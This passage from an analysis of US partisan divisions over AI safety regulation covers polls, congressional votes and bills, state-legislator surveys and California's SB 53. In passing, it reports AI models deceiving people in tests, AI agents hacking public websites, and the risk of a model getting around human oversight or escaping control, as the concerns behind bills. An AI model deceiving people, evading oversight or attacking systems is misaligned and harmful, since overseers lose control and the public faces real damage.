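| Mandatory standards, not "no regulation" | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 77% | 82% | 5 points |
| More regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 61% | 74% | 13 points |
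| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 58% | 80% | 22 points |
| Coordinate with other countries | Balara, May 2026 | about 40% | about 60% | about 20 points |
| National-security testing of the most capable models | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 65% | 56% | 9 points |
| Export controls on AI | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 72% | 61% | 11 points |

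Republican and Democratic voters differ only a little on the principles behind AI rules, but more on what the current government has done. In the Annenberg survey, 31% of Republicans said the government had done about the right amount on AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. Some of those Republicans might well support mandatory standards if Trump proposed them.

On export controls and security testing, Republicans wanted more government action than Democrats did, though the gap on testing is close to what sampling error could produce in a sample that size. Which party wants stricter AI rules therefore depends on the issue. A bill focused on security and competition with China could start with more Republican than Democratic support.

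### Does support survive the details?

Poll questions usually describe a rule without the drawbacks, sponsor and enforcement agency that a real bill would have. The evidence on whether drawbacks change people's answers is mixed. The AI Policy Institute says that its forced-choice questions mentioned drawbacks such as slower innovation, and respondents still preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. People seem more worried about losing ground to other countries, since the September Politico poll found voters split over slowing down if it meant falling behind. But only 43% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) in June that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and another 34% called it somewhat important.

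Higher prices might do more damage to support for AI rules. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, reports a conjoint experiment in which 6,000 Americans and Canadians weighed AI's effects on jobs against its effects on prices. Participants were at least as sensitive to prices as to jobs. If opponents persuaded voters that a safety law would make everyday goods more expensive, the majorities in these polls might shrink a good deal.

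Attaching a politician's name divides voters, but less on AI than on other subjects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrats' 2024 presidential candidate, would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% said "about the same", more than in any other area. Respondents were judging two politicians, however, and a Republican who prefers Trump on AI may still like a testing law that Harris supports. A cleaner test would be to show everyone the same bill, randomly telling some people that Democrats wrote it and others that Republicans did.

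In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues gave 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy either a fictitious political statement about AI and automation or no statement (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). Among those given no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements changed people's views most when they contradicted what those people already believed, so opinions drew slightly closer together. But if the statements had come from Trump or Harris, many people would presumably have rejected the one from the other party's candidate, and opinions might have moved apart.

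The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reported in July that voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favoured a new federal agency to enforce AI rules. But when Navigator let people pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, only a third picked a new agency. Nearly half picked independent experts outside government and the industry, and 21% picked the AI companies. Many people apparently support creating an agency without trusting it much.

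Distrust of Trump's government can't fully explain Democrats' cooler response to national-security testing, the least popular of the eight descriptions of oversight. In October 2025, nine months into Trump's term, more Democrats (54%) than Republicans (45%) supported federal funding for AI research, according to *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026). The word "security" may simply appeal more to Republicans.

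### A partisan battle over jobs

*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, July 2026) reports on a study whose findings seem to conflict with most of these polls. Borwein, Magistro and three colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would gain and who would lose from AI, then used latent class analysis to group them by the pattern of their answers. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, they conclude that beliefs about AI's economic effects already divide voters "along existing partisan lines", and that people who see AI as a threat prefer policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt.

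*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes four groups. "Complementers" expect AI to enhance what workers can do, "Substituters" expect it to replace them, "Skeptics" doubt it will have much impact, and "Uncertains" don't know. Substituters were more likely to support heavy AI regulation, taxes on automation, and restrictions on immigration. This combination is unusual in the United States because it mixes positions associated with Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, and either party could try to win these voters.

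The study is also older than the news report suggests. YouGov did the interviews in November 2023, when Biden was president and ChatGPT was a year old, so the results can't show where the parties' voters stand now. The questions covered wages, prices and hiring, not losing control of AI. A party fight over jobs could still spread to AI safety, because voters who come to see "AI regulation" as the other party's plan for protecting jobs may not check what kind of regulation a bill contains.

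### How much voters care

AI is rising quickly as a priority from a very low base. Navigator asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October, the biggest rise of any issue that year. Most of the rise came after the August poll, in a period that includes the AI laboratories' public warnings. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes but well behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%).

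So four in five people still left AI off a list of five. People sound far more concerned when asked about AI on its own. In the Fox poll in May, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Politicians have more reason to watch how voters rank issues, because voters can't reward a candidate for everything they call urgent. In the AP's poll of midterm voters, about 4 in 10 said the economy was the most important issue and about 3 in 10 said the state of democracy, as PBS News reported in *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026). That leaves about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined.

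Some advocates think AI could decide votes anyway. The Institute for Family Studies surveyed almost 6,200 people, with a focus on five Republican-leaning states and Michigan, and concluded in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that Americans were willing to vote against candidates over AI. But people may not act on what they tell a survey. When Battiston and colleagues offered respondents real petitions on Change.org, almost 43% said they would sign one, and about 3% did. Those petitions were about AI's effects on work, and the experiment took place before AI became a campaign issue, so the gap might be smaller today. Still, the gap would have to shrink a lot before members of Congress had much to fear from voting against AI testing.

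Many people also seem to hold their opinions about AI loosely. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 on AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 on local data centers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first answers perfectly predicted the second. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* quoted one of Fox's pollsters, who said in June that attitudes about AI regulation "remain fluid". Voters who rarely think about an issue and have weak opinions on it are the most likely to take their position from their party.

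## What do the votes in Congress show, from the 99–1 vote onward?

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan to stop states from enforcing AI laws. The margin is weak evidence that the parties agree on AI safety, because senators were voting on who may regulate AI, and at least one of them voted against a plan he had written himself. Republicans and Democrats have since written several AI safety bills together. Neither chamber seems to have held a floor vote on any of them by early December 2026, so the best evidence of where the parties stand comes from who sponsors the bills and how negotiations go.

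### From the House to the Senate floor

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending package at the center of Trump's agenda. The House passed the package 215 to 214, with no Democratic votes in favor. Its version of the moratorium was a ban with no link to federal funding.

The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are mainly non-budgetary out of reconciliation bills like this one, so a plain ban could not stay in the bill. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition on federal money and renamed it a "temporary pause", according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington. States that wanted new money from a federal broadband program would have to leave AI unregulated.

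The two parties disagreed about how much money was at stake. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* puts the figure at $500 million. It reports that the Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, accepted the provision after the committee specified that it did not cover the program's existing $42 billion. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, insisted that the new text still held the $42 billion "hostage".

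Cruz's bigger problem was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, where the country music industry is based. She wanted states to keep their laws protecting recording artists and their laws against child sexual abuse material. Over the last weekend of June, the two senators agreed to cut the moratorium to five years. Under the deal, states could keep enforcing general laws on child safety, deceptive practices and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness, as long as those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Legal analysts warned that this wording would lead to more lawsuits and uncertainty.

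Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it, according to Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She told the Senate that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy or AI copies of artists, and that states had passed them instead. She then joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, also backed the amendment.

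The Senate adopted the amendment early on July 1, during a 27-hour run of votes on the package. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it. He also voted against the whole package later that day, so party loyalty does not explain his vote on the amendment. The package passed 51–50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie.

### What a 99–1 vote can hide

Andrews reports that Blackburn was one of four Republican senators who had vocally opposed the moratorium from the start. If all 47 Democrats (counting the two independents who sit with them) also opposed it, the amendment to remove it had 51 votes with her and 50 without her. A Senate amendment fails on a tie, so on that count her vote was decisive, which would explain why Cruz made so many concessions to win it.

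The final score reveals little about how many Republican senators opposed the moratorium. By the same count, public opposition before the vote was enough for a 51–49 result. The other 48 votes to remove the moratorium came from Republicans who had not vocally opposed it, and we can't tell how many of them disliked it. Cruz certainly didn't, yet he voted to remove it. Once the moratorium was sure to lose, voting to keep it would have achieved nothing and would have given opponents material for an ad about children and Big Tech. The number of Republican senators who wanted to block state AI laws could have been anywhere from 2 (Cruz and Tillis) to 49.

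Even if every senator had voted sincerely, a 99–1 vote could not show whether the parties had divided on the issue, because nearly everyone voted the same way. With 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, the correlation between party and vote was about 0.09. If the one dissenter had been a Democrat, it would have been about 0.11, the maximum for a 99–1 vote in that Senate. NOMINATE, the standard method for estimating legislators' positions from their votes, discards roll calls in which fewer than 2.5% of members were on the losing side for this reason.

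The House vote in May, by contrast, exaggerates the party divide over the moratorium. Nearly all Republicans voted for the package and all Democrats who voted opposed it, a gap of almost 100 points, but the package also covered taxes, health care and much else. On July 3 the House passed the package again without the moratorium, by 218 votes to 214, with two Republicans joining the Democrats against it. House Republicans were almost unanimous both times, so the moratorium can't have had much to do with how they voted. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the package in May and later said she had not known the moratorium was in it. By the time of the Senate vote she was threatening to reject the final bill if the provision stayed.

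None of these votes was about catastrophic risk. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected to federal overreach. Blackburn objected on behalf of children and musicians. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. The vote therefore doesn't show how worried senators were about losing control of AI, since those who dismissed that risk had plenty of other reasons to vote with the 99, and those who feared it might have preferred one strong federal law to fifty state ones. The vote did leave states free to write laws on catastrophic risk.

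Positions taken before the outcome was clear are better evidence. Seventeen of the 27 Republican governors opposed the moratorium, as did 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation. This put them against two of Trump's technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, and companies including Microsoft and Meta, for whom the provision was a top priority. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called the result a loss for both the advisers and the companies. Many Republican officials were evidently willing to defy the White House's advisers over state power, but this doesn't show whether they would do so over AI safety.

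### Preemption comes back

After the vote, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for preemption. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November 2025. Trump wanted it in the must-pass annual defence bill.

That attempt failed in December without a floor vote on preemption. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* describes disagreement among Republicans, some of whom wanted to protect states' power to pass laws on children and fraud. Party divisions are hard to measure in this case because dropping a provision in private leaves no record of who opposed it, and the final vote on a defence bill mostly reflects members' views on defence.

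Trump instead signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. Withholding that money brought back part of the funding condition that 99 senators had voted to remove five months earlier. The order also called for a legislative proposal. States and privacy groups have disputed how far the administration can go without Congress. The dispute was continuing in late November 2026, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) profiled a group that had contested every federal preemption move since the previous December.

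In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but to leave states their general laws on children, fraud and consumer protection, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would also keep control of data center zoning and their own agencies' use of AI. They would lose the power to regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

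These exceptions covered most of what Republican senators had complained about in 2025. They did not cover rules about how companies build and test their most advanced models, which are the subject of most AI safety law. The 2026 fight over preemption was therefore much more about AI safety than the 2025 fight over the moratorium had been. The Senate was also less likely to unite against preemption, since senators worried about child safety or protecting musicians' voices no longer had an obvious reason to object.

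### A bipartisan draft and a Democratic split

In June 2026 two House members tried to trade preemption of state AI laws for federal safety rules. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and two more Democrats, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, joined them.

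According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that build frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, to publish a safety plan. The plan would explain how the company judged whether a model posed a "catastrophic risk", which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. It would also cover the danger that a model used inside the company might get around human oversight. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) notes that the draft would also require independent audits and protect whistleblowers.

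Companies that broke the safety rules could owe up to $1 million a day. A year of violations could cost up to $365 million, which is almost three-quarters of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold but less than 2% for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, but they could still regulate their use. According to a document from Trahan's office, the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. The draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

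Democrats attacked the draft on the day it appeared. Their House commission on AI, led by Ted Lieu of California, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, refused to support it. The American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, opposed its preemption of state laws. So did Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safety rules and had already begun running advertisements in Trahan's home state. ARI's president, a former Democratic congressman, said the bill would turn the existing minimum for state laws into a federal maximum.

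Lieu said he shared Trahan's sense of urgency, so the disagreement was not about whether advanced AI is dangerous. Roll Call reported that Lieu's commission planned to have its own proposal ready by the end of the year, for use if Democrats won the House. The timing probably mattered, because a party that expects to control the House in seven months has less reason to give up state laws for a compromise, especially one the president might not sign.

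Republican leaders didn't embrace the draft either. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supported preemption but wanted Guthrie's committee to write the bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry as well as from labour and civil society. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI introduced so far, but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

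The six sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23 (Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It kept the independent audits and added requirements that vary with the developer's size. It also tied coverage to how much a company spends on AI research, which Franklin said would limit its rules to a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). ARI was less hostile in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) than in its June response, but the bill still included the three years of preemption.

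LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to Guthrie's committee and the House science committee the day it was introduced, and lists no vote. By September Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, was citing Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI. Democrats had argued about her bill for three months without splitting into pro-safety and anti-safety camps.

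### Testing bills in the Senate

A bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, deals with AI safety more directly. It would require the Energy Department to set up a program to test advanced AI and estimate the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. In a September 2026 letter asking for a vote, the two senators wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" and cited swarms of AI agents that had hacked into public websites (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

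Hawley's argument for the bill was fairly mild by his standards. He told Roll Call (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026) that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, and that he wanted to "firm it up". In June Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. A Republican can therefore present mandatory testing as an extension of the president's policy, which is much easier than presenting it as a rebuke. Hawley has also written bills with Democrats on children's use of chatbots and on layoffs caused by AI. Those bills suggest a wider distrust of technology companies, so they are weaker evidence of agreement about AI safety.

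Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, was meanwhile working on a broader bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Its text had not appeared by mid-September, but aides and lobbyists described parts of it to reporters. According to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026), it would make companies responsible for designing safe products and give federal courts a role. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, a standard lawyers call a duty of care (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would also let the government stop the release of unsafe models, and it would override state AI laws.

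This is probably the strongest sign of Republican interest in AI safety in the federal record. Hawley often breaks with his party on business regulation, so his support is weak evidence about other Republicans. But Thune runs the Senate's agenda, and Cruz, who had led the campaign for the 2025 moratorium, was working on the same bill. Neither of them needed to negotiate over a power to block unsafe models if they only wanted to leave AI companies alone. They may have seen such a power as a concession they had to make to get preemption, but they were at least willing to discuss it.

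The bipartisan Senate talks on an AI safety bill stalled within weeks. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By September 29, it was unclear whether they could introduce one before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Preemption was again an obstacle. Cantwell was not part of the talks and had said she opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. On September 16, a coalition including the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the usually left-leaning consumer group Public Citizen wrote to Thune and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, the coalition called for mandatory government standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal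 minimum that states could exceed. Its proposals did not include the preemption that Republican negotiators wanted.

In October, Cantwell published her own AI safety principles, which included a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). The same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Most of the new activity in September had involved both parties, but four weeks before the election Democrats were putting forward plans on their own.

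### The ban on superintelligence

The most restrictive federal bill has no Republican backers. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled it on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Penalties could reach 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

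After the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and win its approval before releasing one. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. But existing models have deceived people in tests, so the ban on precursors could cover systems well short of superintelligence, depending on how the department interpreted it.

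Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but many of Washington's AI safety advocates did not. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". A senator who votes against this bill may well favour mandatory testing, so a roll call would probably make the parties look further apart on AI safety than they are.

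### Sponsors in place of votes

The main AI safety proposals in Congress in the fall of 2026, with the lawmakers leading them, were:

| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats | Main provisions | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Hawley | Blumenthal | Federal testing program, including for loss of control | Sponsors asking for a vote |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin | Trahan, Peters, Subramanyam | Safety plans, independent audits, three-year preemption | In committee |
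| Lieu–Moran | Nathaniel Moran | Lieu | "Kill switch" for powerful models; federal power to order shutdowns | No floor vote |
| Thune–Klobuchar | Thune, Cruz | Klobuchar | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models, preemption | Talks stalled |
| Sanders–Casar | None | Casar, with Sanders (independent) | Ban on superintelligence, development pause, new department | Unveiled in September |

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, also announced an AI kill-switch bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected neither his bill nor the competing bills to advance.

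Four of the five proposals in the table have leaders from both parties, which would be very unlikely if politicians were fully sorted by party on AI safety. But members of Congress look for a partner from the other party because it makes a bill look reasonable, so the even balance of sponsors is partly deliberate. The seven Republicans in the table are about 3% of their party's members in Congress, so they show that a Republican can lead an AI safety bill, but not how the rest would vote.

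The lack of floor votes also doesn't show whether Republicans are united against AI safety rules or divided over them. The majority party's leaders decide which bills reach the floor, and they usually avoid votes that would divide their own members, a practice political scientists call negative agenda control. Republican leaders would have little reason to hold a vote if nearly all their members opposed the rules, and even less if their members were evenly split. The votes that would show which is true are therefore the least likely to happen. Speaker Mike Johnson's decision to send the House home in September without acting on AI is what we would expect in either case.

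Congress can agree on narrower AI bills. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill by Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, that would let victims of sexually explicit AI forgeries sue the people who make or spread them (Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026)). Because that bill concerns a harm with identifiable victims and doesn't require anyone to slow down or give up state laws, its success is poor evidence of how senators would vote on compulsory testing.

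All pending bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then choose what reaches the floor, and Cantwell is in line to chair the committee that Cruz runs now. Democrats could hold the first recorded vote on mandatory testing, and the number of Republicans who supported it would be far more informative than the 99–1 result. The vote would be harder to interpret if Democrats combined testing with liability or a ban on preemption, because Republicans could then vote no without opposing testing. If Trump threatened a veto, the vote would also partly measure how many Republicans were willing to defy him.

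## Do state and local officials divide by party over AI?

Congress has avoided floor votes on AI safety, but state legislatures have held them, and the partisan split has varied by state. New York's Senate passed a bill on catastrophic AI risk almost unanimously, while most Republicans in California's lower house declined to vote for a similar one. Only states run by Democrats have enacted such laws, although a Republican bill was moving through Utah's legislature until the White House opposed it.

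### State legislators before ChatGPT

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, tried to explain why early state AI laws had so much support from both parties. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states replied (about 2%). Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part.

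| Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 70% | 76% | 6 points |
| Would support data privacy legislation | 61% | 70% | 9 points |
| Governments need to regulate AI formally | 38% | 67% | 29 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 18% | 51% | 33 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 29% | 65% | 36 points |
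| Risks outweigh benefits: automating labor | 18% | 30% | 12 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits: online recommendations | 48% | 53% | 5 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 31% | 28% | 3 points |

The survey included roughly 84 Republicans and 43 Democrats, so the margin of error on a gap between the parties is about 18 points. The three largest gaps in the table are probably real, but the survey could easily have missed a moderate gap on the other questions. The few legislators who answered may also have been unusually interested in AI.

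Of the legislators, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. They disagreed about how to regulate it. Most Republicans (53%) wanted government to monitor AI and offer incentives without formal rules, and Republicans were about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support building the government's own AI expertise. In the full sample, 45% supported requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, the option closest to today's safety bills, again with no significant party difference.

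The survey came almost a year before ChatGPT. Its definition of AI mentioned facial recognition, social media algorithms and industrial robots, and it had no question about losing control of AI. It is useful mainly as a record of legislators' early views on AI.

### Four things that can start a party fight

Jacobson and colleagues also studied AI regulations that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. They identify four "partisan triggers" that can turn a new issue into a party issue:

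- **Problem definition**, or what a bill is meant to fix. Legislators from both parties supported bills about secrecy or privacy, but they often divided when sponsors described the problem as racial bias.
- **Policy tool**, or how the bill would fix it. In 2019 Illinois legislators from both parties agreed that employers using AI to review video interviews should tell applicants and get their consent. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against making some employers report applicants' race.
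- **Stakeholders**, the groups that testify and lobby. Republican legislators gave much more weight to private companies than Democrats did, but both parties were willing to listen to academics about AI's ethical risks.
- **Policy field**, which the study calls a "subsystem". Criminal justice and insurance, for example, each have their own lobbies and long-standing party positions, which a new bill can inherit.

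"Subsystem shopping" means choosing the field in which a bill has the best chance. A sponsor might present a bill on police software as a criminal justice measure, a privacy measure or a rule about government computers, and each choice would bring different allies and opponents.

Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk assessment software involved all four triggers. Courts use the software to help decide which defendants to release before trial. Representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored a bill that would have required proof that the software was free of bias. Supporters told a House committee that algorithms could bring racial bias into the courts. One legislator denied that such bias existed, and a defence lawyers' representative argued that cash bail, which the software would help replace, was a more serious source of unfairness. The bill narrowly got out of committee.

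Chaney then dropped the requirement to prove that the software was free from bias, but kept the requirement that the public could inspect how it worked, with no exception for trade secrets. This shifted the bill's focus from bias to secrecy. The American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers, lobbied for the bill, and its director helped draft it. Bail insurers lose business when courts release people without bail, so Republicans who listened to business had a business reason to regulate. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union also described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, which made the bill seem to be about government software in general. Idaho's heavily Republican legislature passed it unanimously.

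Because all four factors helped the Idaho bill, we can't tell from it which mattered most. Two Colorado laws make a better comparison. In 2021 a law against discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote, even though it required only self-testing and self-reporting, without enforcement. A much tougher 2022 law, which paused new purchases of facial recognition tools by police and schools, won some Republican votes. The choice of policy tool evidently doesn't determine by itself whether a vote splits by party.

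Very different groups testified on the two bills. In 2021, 14 witnesses from insurance and business opposed the bill or asked for major changes, 12 civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. In 2022, six academics supported the facial recognition bill and only two witnesses opposed it. Including schools in that bill may also have kept it from becoming another argument about policing. But this compares only two laws, which differed in several ways, and the study covers only bills that passed, so it leaves out any that failed because of party conflict.

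Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans could accept a disclosure rule as the most regulation they would ever need to support, while Democrats accepted it as a first step. If so, the parties would divide once somebody proposed more regulation.

### Local officials agreed on the dangers

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) used much larger samples of elected county, municipal and township officials, with 524 surveyed in 2022 and a separate sample of 504 in 2023. The results therefore cover the months before and after the release of ChatGPT.

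In 2022, 75% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans agreed that the government should regulate AI. Jacobson and colleagues found a similar gap among state legislators on formal regulation, 29 points compared with 32 here, which makes the smaller survey a little more credible. A year later, support had risen to 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans, halving the gap to 16 points. The margin of error for such a change is about 11 points, so the narrowing is probably more than noise. But when Hatz and colleagues controlled for age, education and other traits in a regression, the difference between the parties' trends was not statistically significant. Biden was president during both surveys, so a change of party in the White House can't explain the rise in Republican support.

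The officials' expectations of AI differed significantly by party on only two of 17 questions about its likely effects between 2025 and 2050, which ranged from jobs to the risk of war between great powers. Those two were physical health and quality of life, and Republicans were somewhat more pessimistic than Democrats about both.

Party made a significant difference to officials' support for 13 of 15 specific policy proposals, and Democrats were more supportive of all 13. The exceptions were stricter data privacy rules and a ban on police use of facial recognition. On a five-point scale of agreement, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was about 1.7 points for a universal basic income but only about 0.6 for rules to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair", which 72% of all officials supported. These gaps are twice the published coefficients because the regression coded Democrats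 as 0, independents as 1 and Republicans as 2. Local officials were therefore divided mostly over taxes and welfare, as their parties usually are, and less over making AI safe. However, the safety question also mentioned fairness, which may have put off some Republicans who would support safety rules alone.

### How California's Republicans voted

California has the most informative votes on AI safety so far. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener that aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose an alternative (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, *SB 53*, 2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025.

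LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists three floor votes:

| Vote on SB 53 | Yes | No | Absent or not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, May 2025 | 37 | 0 | 3 |
| Assembly, September 2025 | 59 | 7 | 14 |
| Senate, final approval, September 2025 | 29 | 8 | 3 |

The Senate had 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans, so at least seven Republicans must have voted for the bill in May. But that version was much milder and mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. Wiener added the main safety requirements in July, after the governor's experts published their final report. According to a California State Senate press release, large developers would have to disclose their safety protocols and risk evaluations, and report critical incidents, such as a loss of control over a model, within 15 days. The state's attorney general could seek civil penalties.

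FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists the Assembly members who voted yes in September. They were 55 of the 60 Democrats and 4 of the 20 Republicans, a party gap of 72 points. Only seven members voted no, so at least nine Republicans did not vote. Abstaining has the same effect as voting no in the Assembly, because a bill needs a majority of all 80 members, but it lets a politician avoid going on record against a safety law. In a committee vote the day before, one Republican voted yes, one voted no and two did not vote, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025). The Senate's final 29–8 result is about what a party-line vote would produce with three members absent.

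SB 53 lost Republican votes even though Wiener had made concessions, which fits the idea that agreement between the parties ends when a bill starts to require more of companies. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill and that the final version created no new liability for harm caused by AI. National politics may also have contributed, because Republican leaders in Washington spent that summer arguing that states should not regulate AI.

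### New York's near-unanimous vote

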